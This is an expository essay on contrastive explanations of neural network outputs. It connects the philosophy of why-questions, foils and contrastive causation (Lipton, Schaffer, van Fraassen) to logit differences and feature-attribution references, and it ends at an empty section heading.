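# Fixing the Contrast Class in Contrastive Explanations of Neural Network Outputs

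## Background: facts, foils and feature scores

A contrastive explanation states why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers developed the idea using examples such as famines, illnesses and races, and researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI, the study of how to explain the outputs of AI systems to people) now apply it to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. Some networks are classifiers, which map an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a stretch of text.

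Anyone with access to a neural network can print out every number in it, run it on a photograph, and still be unable to give a useful explanation of why the output was "crow". This is partly because networks are so large, and partly because "why crow?" doesn't specify what else the output might have been. The features that separate crows from magpies may not be the ones that separate crows from emus, so naming the alternative makes the question more definite. Some philosophers go further and claim that most of the apparent dependence of causal claims on context disappears once the speaker has stated the alternatives, and that what remains is a matter of fact. If they are right, and if the view carries over to networks, people who name the same alternatives should get the same explanation.

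### Why-questions and their foils

Miller (2018) uses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" as an example in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. The asker may want to know why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. Each of these questions needs a different answer. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

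The fact is the event that occurred, and a foil is an alternative that did not occur. The contrast class of a why-question is the set of foils the asker has in mind, and it contains at least one. When nobody names a foil, listeners usually guess one from tone and circumstances. Miller notes that people are good at this, but software has no tone of voice to guess from.

Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" does not help much, because not-P covers many alternatives. "Elizabeth did not open the door" covers her leaving it closed, her opening the window instead, and Michael opening the door. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller argues that a full answer to "why P rather than not-P?" would have to list all the causes of P. A specific foil shortens the list. In Miller's example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, six legs are enough to explain the label "beetle"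 rather than "spider", because spiders have eight, but not enough to explain "beetle" on its own, because bees and flies also have six. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a spout may explain why a vessel counts as a teapot rather than a vase without fully explaining why it is a teapot.

Van Bouwel and Weber, as Miller reports, do not accept that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask "why P?" out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that the right reply is an unbroken causal chain. A network's computation, from the input to the final layer, is such a chain, and it is available in full. So "why crow?" arguably has an answer without a foil, but that answer consists of millions of multiplications. Most people who ask want to hear about a few features, and as a request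 for those, the question is incomplete without a foil.

### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton proposes that a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" must meet the difference condition, which requires citing a causal difference, something that helped to cause P and has no counterpart in the history behind Q's not happening. In *Making a Difference*, he illustrates this with paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's infection is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains the contrast.

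Lipton's requirement of a missing counterpart is a response to David Lewis's rival account, in which one explains P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis's example was his trip to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains it, but his wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places and the wish would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. The two accounts agree on this case, but they would differ if Oxford had also invited him. The Monash invitation still would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it counts as an explanation under Lewis's rule. Lipton thinks it plainly no longer is one, and his condition excludes it because the Oxford invitation is the counterpart.

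Lipton's account leaves two gaps that matter for neural networks. One concerns foils without a second case to examine. Smith can be compared with Jones, but when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one thermometer and no second case that lacks a corresponding rise in temperature. Lipton admits that the notion of a counterpart does not apply here, and he suggests, without working it out, that the account needs a counterfactual part about how things would have been otherwise. A network's output on a single photograph is much more like the thermometer than like Smith and Jones. The network runs once on one photograph, and the foil is an output that never occurred, so somebody has to supply a second case in order to find a difference.

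The other gap is what an explanation requires when fact and foil differ in several causal respects, including ones that work against each other. Lipton observes that they seldom differ in only one, and that a full account would have to cover these cases. Such cases are normal in a network with thousands of input features.

### Logits and softmax

A classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores are its logits, and the class with the highest logit is the output. Language models work the same way, with a logit for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that class k, with logit $z_k$, gets the probability

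$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If two classes have logits 2 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, and their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount. A logit of 7 therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether its class is the output. The difference between two logits always equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, whatever the other classes' logits are. When an explanation has a named foil, the quantity to explain is usually the fact's logit minus the foil's.

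### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image or a token in a text, a score for its contribution to an output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard formal definition. Let F be the network's function and $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ the input. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, one per feature, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to F(x) relative to another input, $x'$. The paper, like many others, calls $x'$ the baseline. Input reference is a clearer name for the alternative input, or alternative value of a feature, with which the actual one is compared.

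They argue for the reference from ordinary habits of blame. A person who blames an event on a cause tacitly compares what happened with what would have happened in the cause's absence. A network needs some stand-in for absence, and the authors suggest a black image for an image network and a vector of zeros for a text network. Their own method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. At each point on the line it takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature; it then accumulates the slopes and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature has moved. The scores satisfy a condition called completeness:

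$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The scores divide up the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the reference. A feature that has the same value in the input and the reference therefore gets a score of zero, however much it matters elsewhere.

The slope at the actual input can be computed without a reference, but judging whether it is the right score for a feature requires one. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that relies on the slope gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. They count this as a defect of slopes, and for their purpose it is one. But the complaint depends on the reference x = 0. Moving x from 1.5, where the output is already 1, to 2 changes nothing, so zero is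 the right score relative to that reference. Some papers address the choice of reference specifically, including *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025).

### A toy classifier

A made-up bird classifier with three classes is small enough to check by hand. Its two binary features are W, which is 1 if the bird has large wings, and P, which is 1 if it has a white patch. Its logits are as follows.

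| Class | Logit | Value at W = 1, P = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| crow | 1 + 3W − 2P | 4 |
| magpie | 3W + 2P | 3 |
| emu | 2 − 2W | 0 |

The actual bird has large wings and no white patch, so W = 1 and P = 0, the logits are 4, 3 and 0, and the output is crow. A real classifier would pass pixels through many layers, and its logits would not be simple weighted sums. Because the logits here are weighted sums, the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the other, so if two attributions of the same logit disagree, an interaction between the features can't be the reason.

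### An alternative output and an alternative input

An explanation of the output "crow" can involve two kinds of alternative. The foil is an alternative output, such as magpie or emu. The input reference is an alternative input, such as a bird with small wings and no patch, or one with large wings and a patch. Someone who asks "why crow rather than magpie?" has chosen a foil but not yet a reference. Miller warns against confusing the two, since some writers use "counterfactual" for both. He uses "counterfactual" only for the hypothetical case in which a cause is absent, and "foil" for the hypothetical outcome.

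Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show how much feature scores can change when only the foil changes. They gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution scores usually put the most weight on the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token helps explain why the verb ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end in "-ing" too. When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the scores pointed to "dog", and when the foil was "walking", they pointed to "stop".

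Methods of this kind still need a reference on the input side. One of the three methods that Yin and Neubig adapt replaces a token with zeros and measures how the outputs change, so the zeros are the reference. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) object that scores for a single class answer only "why P?" They ask instead why an image classifier favoured beagle over English foxhound, and they divide the logit difference between those breeds among visual concepts that they extract from the network. They do this with integrated gradients, which also requires a reference. They choose zero for every concept, which they interpret as the absence of all the concepts.

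Jonathan Schaffer's account of causation includes alternatives to both the cause and the effect, so that c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*. This is a thesis about causation itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes it from the more modest thesis that explanations are contrastive. Someone who accepts only the modest thesis can hold that foils merely help select which of the many causes to mention, and that what the causes are doesn't depend on any contrast.

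### Context in the question and context in the answer

A peasant in India may explain a famine there by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton did not originate this example, but he explains the difference by saying that the two are asking different questions. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Context-dependence of the question is this variation in the alternatives speakers have in mind when they ask why. Hardly anyone disputes that stating the foil removes it.

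The answer is context-dependent if what counts as correct still varies after the speakers have stated the alternatives. Suppose instead that the peasant and the official both ask why there is a famine this year rather than last year, and that since last year the rains have failed and the government has run down its stores. If the drought is the correct answer for the peasant and the empty stores are the correct answer for the official, then correctness depends on who is asking, even when the foil is the same.

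One can resist that description by saying that both differences are causes, that this is equally true for both people, and that each mentions the cause he has some use for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this reply as the view that context affects what it is appropriate to assert, but not what is true. Bas van Fraassen, however, holds that the asker's situation also determines which kinds of factor are relevant to an answer, so stating the contrast class does not fully specify the question.

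The issue is more exact for attribution scores, because the answer is a list of numbers. Two people who explain "crow" differently because one is contrasting it with magpies and the other with emus have asked different questions. But if they agree on the network, the bird, the foil and the reference, and can still give W different scores without either making a mistake, then the scores depend on something besides the foil and the reference.

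## The view that stating the alternatives removes the dependence on context

"The drought caused the famine" mentions only a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes the view that causation relates just two things as widely assumed but seldom defended. Rival views add an alternative to the effect, an alternative to the cause, or both. Contrastivists, who accept one of these rival views, regard the sentence as an abbreviation. They think people accept it in one conversation and reject it in another because the omitted alternatives differ, and that stating those alternatives should remove the conflict.

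### The train switch

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer (2013) argues for stating an alternative to both the cause and the effect, using a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train down a damaged track, where it derails. "Local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Somebody sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. The question is whether setting the switch to local caused them to arrive at all, not whether it caused them to arrive slowly.

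Schaffer thinks that whether setting the switch to local caused the passengers' arrival depends on which other setting one has in mind. If everyone in a conversation had assumed the switch was set to broken and is wondering why the train didn't derail, they will accept that setting it to local caused the arrival. People who had expected express and never considered broken will reject the same sentence, because the passengers would have arrived anyway. Both groups are talking about the same event, since the switch was set only once.

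The speaker has to name an alternative to the slow arrival as well as the other switch setting, because setting the switch to local rather than express affected how fast the passengers arrived but not whether they arrived. The full claim has the form "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*". If c and e both happened, the claim is true under Schaffer's test if and only if, roughly, e\* would have occurred had c\* occurred. With two alternatives to c and two to e, there are four claims to test.

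| Alternative to setting the switch to local | Alternative to arriving slowly | What would have happened | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | derailing | the train derails | true |
| broken | arriving quickly | the train derails | false |
| express | derailing | the train arrives quickly | false |
| express | arriving quickly | the train arrives quickly | true |

Nothing in the table depends on who is speaking. An engineer and a lawyer who both have the first row in mind will get the same answer, and all they need to know is where each track leads. In this sense, stating the alternatives is supposed to remove the dependence on context.

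The test also works on the toy bird classifier, which outputs "crow" for a bird with large wings and no white patch. With a patch, the output would have been "magpie", so the absence rather than presence of a patch caused "crow" rather than "magpie". With small wings, the output would have been "emu", so having large rather than small wings caused "crow" rather than "emu", but it did not cause "crow" rather than "magpie".

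The word "roughly" covers cases of pre-emption, in which a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose a second signaller would have set the switch to local if the first had left it on broken. The train would then have arrived safely whatever the first signaller did, so a simple counterfactual test implies that her action didn't cause the safe arrival, although most people would say that it did. Northcott acknowledges in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* that almost everyone has taken such cases to refute the simple theory. He thinks a contrastive version can survive them, partly because he has found pre-emption cases in which, according to experiments, people's intuitions don't contradict it.

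### Where the alternatives come from

Causal contextualism is the thesis that, because of how the word "causes" works, the same causal sentence can be true in one context and false in another even when the facts are the same. Schaffer argues that the alternatives shift between contexts, and that causal claims needn't also be relative to a model or to a standard of normal behaviour.

Schaffer discusses Hilary Putnam's example of Venusians who land on Earth, see a forest fire and blame it on the oxygen in the atmosphere. Forest rangers would blame the lightning. In Schaffer's account, the Venusians are comparing Earth's atmosphere with one that has no oxygen, whereas the rangers take the oxygen for granted and want to know what ignited the trees. With the alternatives stated, the Venusians' claim is that the presence rather than absence of oxygen caused a fire rather than no fire, which is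 true whoever says it. John Stuart Mill had complained of the "capricious manner" in which people choose one condition among many and call it the cause. Schaffer replies that the choice of contrasts is capricious, but what counts as the cause given those contrasts is predictable.

Emphasis and wording can also suggest a contrast. People accept that Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death, but not that his drinking hemlock *at dusk* did. The first emphasis suggests wine as the alternative, and the second suggests a different time. In another example, the tennis player John McEnroe becomes tense and serves awkwardly. His tension seems to have caused him to serve awkwardly, but not to have caused him to serve. Schaffer thinks "serve awkwardly" suggests serving gracefully as the alternative, while "serve" suggests standing still.

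### Northcott, Woodward and Pincock

So far each slot has held a single alternative. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, puts a set of alternatives in each slot and finds that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause lead to one of the alternatives to the effect. In the railway example, suppose the alternatives to local are broken and express, and the only alternative to arriving is derailing. Broken leads to a derailment and express does not, so the case is not uniform, and the claim that setting the switch to local caused the arrival has no definite truth value. If he is right, a question can still lack an answer after stating the alternatives has made it precise.

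The requirement applies only from alternative causes to alternative effects. In one of Northcott's examples, a defence minister's taking office leads to a higher budget. Every alternative minister must lead to one of the lower budgets in the contrast class, but the class may also include budgets that no alternative minister would have chosen. Northcott also considers whether the cause might have a natural alternative, a "neutral level" at which the relevant property is completely absent. He objects that picking out such a level already presupposes an alternative to the effect.

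James Woodward bases his argument for contrasts on manipulation, not conversation. As Schaffer quotes him, manipulating a cause means changing it from one state to a specific alternative, and the effect depends on which alternative that is. "Moving the switch off local" does not describe a single manipulation, because moving it to broken wrecks the train and moving it to express speeds the train up. If people are to learn from causal claims what would happen under manipulation, the claims have to include information about specific changes, so Woodward concludes that all causal claims must be interpretable as contrastive. Of the arguments in this section, this one applies most directly to networks, because a researcher can set any number inside a network to any value but has to choose which value.

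Pincock (2018), in *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation*, uses contrasts to limit the role of context in explanation. He starts from pluralism, the view that there are many relations of explanatory relevance, so that a fact may be relevant to an outcome in one way and irrelevant in another. Pluralism seems to make explanation depend heavily on context, since something has to determine which relation matters on a given occasion. Pincock proposes that what is explained is always a contrast, and that contrasts come in types. If the type of contrast determines which relation matters, context has only a small role left. He illustrates this with the old dispute between natural theology and natural selection over the structure of bees' honeycombs.

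Pincock's proposal is more ambitious than Schaffer's test. The test assumes one kind of dependence, that of outcomes on earlier events, and leaves only the alternatives to be specified. Pincock also needs the contrast to select the kind of dependence. For a neural network, "crow rather than magpie" would have to determine what sort of fact about the network is relevant, as well as which class to compare with crow. It is not obvious that a pair of class names can do this.

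### Causation without a slot for contrasts

Causal invariantists think that context affects whether a causal claim is appropriate, but not whether it is true. According to Schaffer, David Lewis wanted to analyse a "broad and nondiscriminatory" concept of causation, on which the oxygen and the lightning are both causes of the fire. On this view, people single out the lightning because there are many reasons to leave a true claim unsaid, such as that it is irrelevant or that everyone already knows it.

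*A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo 2015) develops this view in response to Schaffer. It defines "c causes e" as true if and only if, roughly, both events occur and at least one relevant alteration of c (a non-actual alternative to it) would have led to something significantly different from e. Removing the event altogether is always a relevant alteration, and so is anything between the event and its removal, such as a smaller dose of poison. An alteration can also be relevant because some norm calls for it, whether a moral norm, a statistical one, or one about how a device should work. These norms reflect human interests, but general ones that don't change with the conversation.

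This definition also relies on alternatives, and Montminy and Russo acknowledge Woodward as an influence. So the argument from manipulation does not favor either side, because it is a reason to think that causation involves alternatives, but not that speakers choose them.

### Three arguments against invariantism

Schaffer's first argument is that no known rule of conversation explains why people reject the claims in his examples. The standard rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A ranger who says that oxygen caused the fire breaks only the rule about relevance, and irrelevant truths do not sound false. Kierkegaard described a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!", and nobody who hears him starts to doubt it. But "Setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers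 to arrive" does sound false, so the rule about relevance does not explain why people reject it.

His second argument is that people deny such claims rather than just leaving them unsaid. The rangers will say that the oxygen did not cause the fire. If the invariantist is right, this denial is false and just as irrelevant as the original claim, so a rule about relevance can't explain why anyone would assert it.

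The third argument uses a standard test for what a speaker suggests without saying. A referee who praises a philosopher's handwriting suggests that she is a poor philosopher, but he can cancel the suggestion by adding that he didn't mean that. Schaffer finds that cancelling doesn't make his examples sound right. "The oxygen caused the fire, but I don't mean that the lightning played no role" sounds just as wrong coming from a ranger. Schaffer does not claim that the three arguments are decisive.

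Montminy and Russo answer that the ranger's remark is uninformative as well as irrelevant, and that the wording makes it sound worse than it is. "Caused" often suggests "was *the* cause", and everyone agrees that what counts as the cause depends on context. They seriously doubt that the rangers would call it false that the oxygen was *a* cause of the fire. Neither they nor Schaffer offer survey evidence about what people would say. Schaffer's treatment is also incomplete, since he admits that he can't say which proposition the rangers are denying if no alternative to oxygen is under consideration.

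Montminy and Russo explain denials that depend on emphasis differently. Suppose Roger has scraped his knee, and a friend tells him that he is not going to die. This is literally false, because Roger is mortal, but everyone accepts it because they understand it to mean that he won't die from the scrape. Similarly, people can properly deny a true sentence when they are really denying an expanded version of it. Someone who denies that drinking hemlock *at dusk* killed Socrates is denying that the hour made a difference. The same mechanism applies to sentences that aren't about causation. "In the UK, driving on the right *at noon* is illegal" also sounds false, but few people would conclude that "illegal" has a hidden slot for contrasts.

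In the tennis case, Montminy and Russo regard the tension as a borderline cause of the serve. They think the sentence sounds bad because it presupposes that the tension mattered to whether McEnroe served at all. This would explain why Schaffer's attempt at cancelling fails. He adds "I don't mean to suggest that it was the only factor", which cancels a different suggestion and leaves the misleading one in place.

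Montminy and Russo also object to how Schaffer uses his examples. A case supports contextualism only if the facts stay the same while the conversation changes, and they doubt that this is true of the train switch. If the switch started on broken and somebody moved it to local, they find it hard to see how anyone could deny that this caused the arrival. If broken was never a serious possibility, the claim is arguably false, but then the facts are different. They make the same complaint about a case that Northcott takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which an assassin's captain shouts "Fire!" and the intended victim hears him, ducks and survives. Northcott changes the facts to get different answers about whether the shout saved the victim. He gets a "no" by adding that a crowd was about to carry the victim out of range anyway, and a "yes" by adding that the captain had planned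 to give a silent signal.

I think this objection weakens the train switch example as evidence about the short sentence, but it doesn't affect the table. The verdicts in the table depend only on where the tracks lead, and both sides can accept them.

### Once every "rather than" is on the page

Suppose an assassin puts 5 mg of poison in a victim's coffee after considering 10 mg, and either dose would have killed him. Montminy and Russo point out that if 10 mg is the only alternative anyone has in mind, Schaffer's view allows people to say truly that putting 5 mg of poison in the coffee was not a cause of the death. Nobody would be tempted to say that, so the case is a strong counterexample to the idea that the alternatives in people's minds decide whether a sentence that leaves them out is true. But both sides accept the longer sentence that states the alternatives, "Putting in 5 mg rather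 than 10 mg did not cause death rather than survival."

The agreement is fairly general. Montminy and Russo can interpret "as opposed to" without adding a slot to causation. On their reading, drinking hemlock at dusk as opposed to some other time caused Socrates's death only if drinking it at dusk caused his death and drinking it at some other time would not have. In the railway case, it is then false that setting the switch to local as opposed to express caused the arrival. Schaffer's test gives the same result when the alternative to arriving is derailing. One can also derive their short sentence from the table by deciding which settings are relevant and checking whether any of them would have led to a significantly different outcome.

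The two views differ over which alternatives are allowed. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and they wilt, his failure is a cause. The Queen of England didn't water them either, and they would have survived if she had. So according to the counterfactual test, her not watering them rather than watering them caused them to wilt rather than blossom. Montminy and Russo report that Schaffer accepts this as true and says it sounds wrong because the alternative is far-fetched. He is then appealing to what is appropriate to say, a kind of explanation he rejects when invariantists offer it. In Montminy and Russo's view, the Queen's failure is not a cause, because no norm gives her a reason to water the flowers and so her watering them is not a relevant alteration. Their reading of "as opposed to" would make the contrastive sentence false as well, since it includes the claim that her failure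 caused the flowers to wilt.

*Contrastive Causation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simpler example of the same problem. The speaker ate a full English breakfast and is now giving a talk. Eating that breakfast rather than poisoned porridge made the difference to whether the talk happened, but it seems absurd to call the breakfast a cause of the talk. The speaker concludes that a contrastive theory needs an account of which alternatives are admissible, that the context has to supply this account, and that contrasts are redundant once the theory includes context.

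The last step seems too quick to me. In the slides' definition, the context fixes an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the effect, and the verdict depends on whether the alternative effect would have followed from the alternative cause. Two contexts that fix the same alternatives must therefore give the same verdict. The examples do show that stating the alternatives doesn't make them sensible. A person who asks about poisoned porridge gets a true but useless answer, and avoiding such answers requires a further standard for choosing alternatives.

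Philosophers disagree about how much of the remaining dispute is about causation and how much is about the word "cause". Montminy and Russo think the semantics has direct metaphysical implications, because Schaffer is committed to saying that nothing simply causes anything else. On the related question of whether explanations are contrastive, Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a compatibilist view on which the two camps disagree only about language. Céspedes and Baumann (2022), in *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, defend a contextualism that they consider compatible with both two-place and contrastive causation. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is any such thing as *the* causal relation, and would rather describe the many ways events can be connected. Someone who only wants to know what would have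 happened under a stated alternative does not need to settle these questions.

### Two alternatives from one question

Schaffer concedes at the end that he can't say how a conversation supplies the alternatives when nobody states them. Linguists have good reason to think that conversations have a "question under discussion", which amounts to a set of possible answers. If John, Billy and Mary are the only people under consideration, "Who ate the cookies?" has eight possible answers, from all of them to none of them. Such a set is a natural source of contrasts, but a double contrast needs two sources, one for the cause and one for the effect, and a single question may not provide both.

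A question about causes may not supply an alternative to either the cause or the effect. Suppose a king has eaten soup and died, and people are discussing whether the two events are connected. They take for granted that he ate the soup and that he died, so their question includes no alternative meal or outcome. Montminy and Russo use this case against Schaffer. If the rangers can't truly call the oxygen a cause because they take its presence for granted, it is hard to see how the people discussing the king could truly call the soup a cause.

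Schaffer considers whether every causal claim comes with a double question, "What happened, and why?" The first half would supply alternatives to the effect, and the second half alternatives to the cause. He wants evidence for this beyond its usefulness to him, and he isn't convinced that there is any. He also can't find signs that the grammar of "cause" has hidden places for the two contrasts. He concludes that nobody, contextualist or invariantist, yet has a decent account of how causal claims depend on context.

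Speakers can avoid the difficulty by stating both alternatives, but an ordinary why-question states only one. This matters little in the railway example, because only one setting leads to a fast arrival, so anyone who asks why the train arrived slowly rather than quickly has in effect picked out the express setting. But a photograph has thousands of pixels, and an enormous number of different changes to them would turn the output from "crow" to "magpie", so the foil "magpie" does not pick out a single input reference.

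## The view that the asker's situation cannot be left out

Pragmatists about explanation hold that a good explanation depends on who is asking and why, even after the asker has named a foil. Their reason is that the foil doesn't specify the input reference. According to Bas van Fraassen, it also doesn't specify what kind of factor the asker wants to hear about.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, identifies explanations with answers to why-questions. A statement about the weather becomes an explanation only by answering somebody's question, and the words of that question alone don't settle what is being asked. "Which one do you want?" is about apples if the speaker is carrying a basket of apples, and van Fraassen thinks "why?" depends on context in a similar way.

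### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple (P, X, R). The topic P is the fact that the asker wants explained. The contrast class X, as he defines it, contains P as well as its foils. The relevance relation R determines which kinds of fact can serve as an answer. A direct answer has the form "P rather than the other members of X because A", where A is a truth that bears the relation R to P and X.

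Van Fraassen's example is the question "Why is this conductor warped?" Suppose a technician, a physicist and a visitor all want to know why it warped rather than keeping its shape. The technician wants to know what events led to the warping, and her answer is that somebody closed a switch. The physicist knows about the switch and wants to know the standing conditions that gave it this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. The visitor assumes the warping has a purpose and wants to know what it does for the machine. All three share a fact and a foil, but an answer that satisfies one won't satisfy the others.

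Similarly, a birdwatcher and a developer might both ask why the toy bird classifier gave "crow" rather than "magpie". The birdwatcher wants to know which feature of the bird led to that output, and the answer is that it had no white patch. The developer can already see that there is no patch. She wants to know why a patch counts in favour of "magpie" at all, so she needs to know about the training examples.

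Most philosophers think that a tower's height explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round. Van Fraassen's best-known illustration is a short story meant to provide a context in which that order is reversed. An old French nobleman says that he built his tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. His housemaid instead explains the height by the shadow. She says that he killed a woman he loved on that spot and made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love.

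The tower story is weaker evidence than the conductor example. The nobleman and the maid disagree about what happened, so their answers don't differ only because they find different things relevant. The maid's explanation also cites the nobleman's vow about the shadow, which came before the tower and is an ordinary cause of its height.

### Kennedy and the stars

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen places no restriction on the relevance relation. They asked why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and chose astral influence as the relevance relation. A true report of the positions of the stars and planets could then count as an explanation of the date of his death. They concluded that, on van Fraassen's theory, almost anything can explain almost anything.

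Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, turn this into a dilemma. Van Fraassen can exclude the stars by restricting R, but then he has to say which relations are explanatory. This is one of the traditional problems of explanation that his supporters had hoped pragmatic considerations alone would resolve.

Van Fraassen's theory has a second stage that could rule out bad answers. After context has fixed the question, he evaluates the answers using the part of science that people in that context accept as background, and modern science doesn't include astrology. But the accepted background is itself part of the context, so the report about the stars would still do well among people who accept astrology.

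The more effective reply is to accept a restriction. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, require that an answer to a why-question cite a cause. They use a case from Salmon to show why. If someone doesn't know that men can't become pregnant, hearing that a man takes birth control pills may make it less surprising that he hasn't become pregnant. The pills still don't explain it, because they had no effect on whether he became pregnant. The stars fail as an explanation for the same reason. Harding and colleagues note that a follower of van Fraassen could adopt the causal restriction too, but that would mean accepting the side of the dilemma on which pragmatics alone no longer determines what counts as an explanation.

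The restriction also changes what van Fraassen's cases show. In one, which he took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, a physician attributes a death in a road accident to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the bend. Van Fraassen concludes that no single relation of relevance is common to all explanations. Harding and colleagues reply that all four people are citing parts of one causal model, and that they choose different parts because their audiences need different information. If the physician had seen the crash and were testifying about whether the driver was distracted, she shouldn't describe internal injuries, whatever her profession.

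### Explanations that help someone decide

To say which cause is the best one to mention, Harding and colleagues model a conversation between a speaker, who knows the causal facts, and a listener, who has a decision to make. The listener starts with probabilities for several causal structures. On hearing "because A", he discards the structures in which A isn't a cause of the fact, and then he chooses an action. An explanation m is good to the extent that it improves his choice:

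$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a).$$

Here π(a | m) is the probability that he takes action a after hearing m, π(a) is the probability that he would have taken it without hearing m, and R(a) is the reward for taking action a, given the actual facts. The goals behind the rewards can be abstract, so the model also applies to people who ask why but aren't about to do anything practical.

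In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know whether fires like this need thatch, drought, both or either, and he considers the four possibilities equally likely. In fact they need both. Bob's own roof is thatched. He gets 0 if he replaces it. If he keeps it, he gets 1 if thatch plays no part in such fires and −1 if it does. In a variant, he is deciding whether to move away from the drought, with corresponding payoffs. Listeners in the model usually choose the action that looks better to them, and a parameter sets how reliably they do so. With that parameter at 1 and a listener who takes the speaker's words literally, the probabilities of the right choice are as follows.

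| What Bob hears | Replaces his roof | Moves away |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62% | 62% |
| "because the roof was thatched" | 73% | 58% |
| "because there was a drought" | 58% | 73% |

Both answers are true, both rule out one of Bob's four possibilities, and the foil is always "no fire". But the thatch is the better answer if Bob is thinking about his roof, and the drought is better if he is thinking of moving. The less useful answer leaves him slightly worse off than no answer. The example is a little fragile, though, because it relies on Bob not always taking the action with the higher expected reward. If he did, then with these payoffs he would replace his roof in all three rows, and the choice of answer would make no difference.

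Listeners can also learn from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose Bob is late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and asks a friend why Charlie is cross. Bob already knows that his lateness is one cause, but the answer "Because you were late" is still useful to him. The friend would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob learns that he only needs to apologise for being late.

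When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do, Harding and colleagues assume that he wants to be able to change the outcome in similar situations, which is a reasonable default. Suppose that 10% of houses are thatched and that there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference during droughts, or 60% of the time, but ending the drought makes a difference only to the 10% of houses with thatch. The speaker should therefore mention the thatch. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof makes a difference 40% of the time and ending the drought makes a difference 90% of the time, so she should mention the drought. This fits experiments in which people preferred to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both causes, and the usual one when either was enough.

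Van Fraassen offered three criteria for preferring one answer to another: it is more probable, it favours the topic more strongly over the rest of the contrast class, and other answers don't make it redundant. Harding and colleagues object that he never explains how to combine these criteria. They add that the last one always favours later links in a causal chain, whereas some experiments have found that people prefer earlier ones.

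Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson apply a similar outlook to medical AI in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022). They treat explainability as relative to an audience and a purpose, rather than as a single property that a system has or lacks. Their case study is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will regain consciousness. A doctor choosing a treatment and an engineer looking for a fault could both ask why such a model predicted recovery rather than no recovery, but they would use the answer differently.

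### Guessing a foil that nobody has stated

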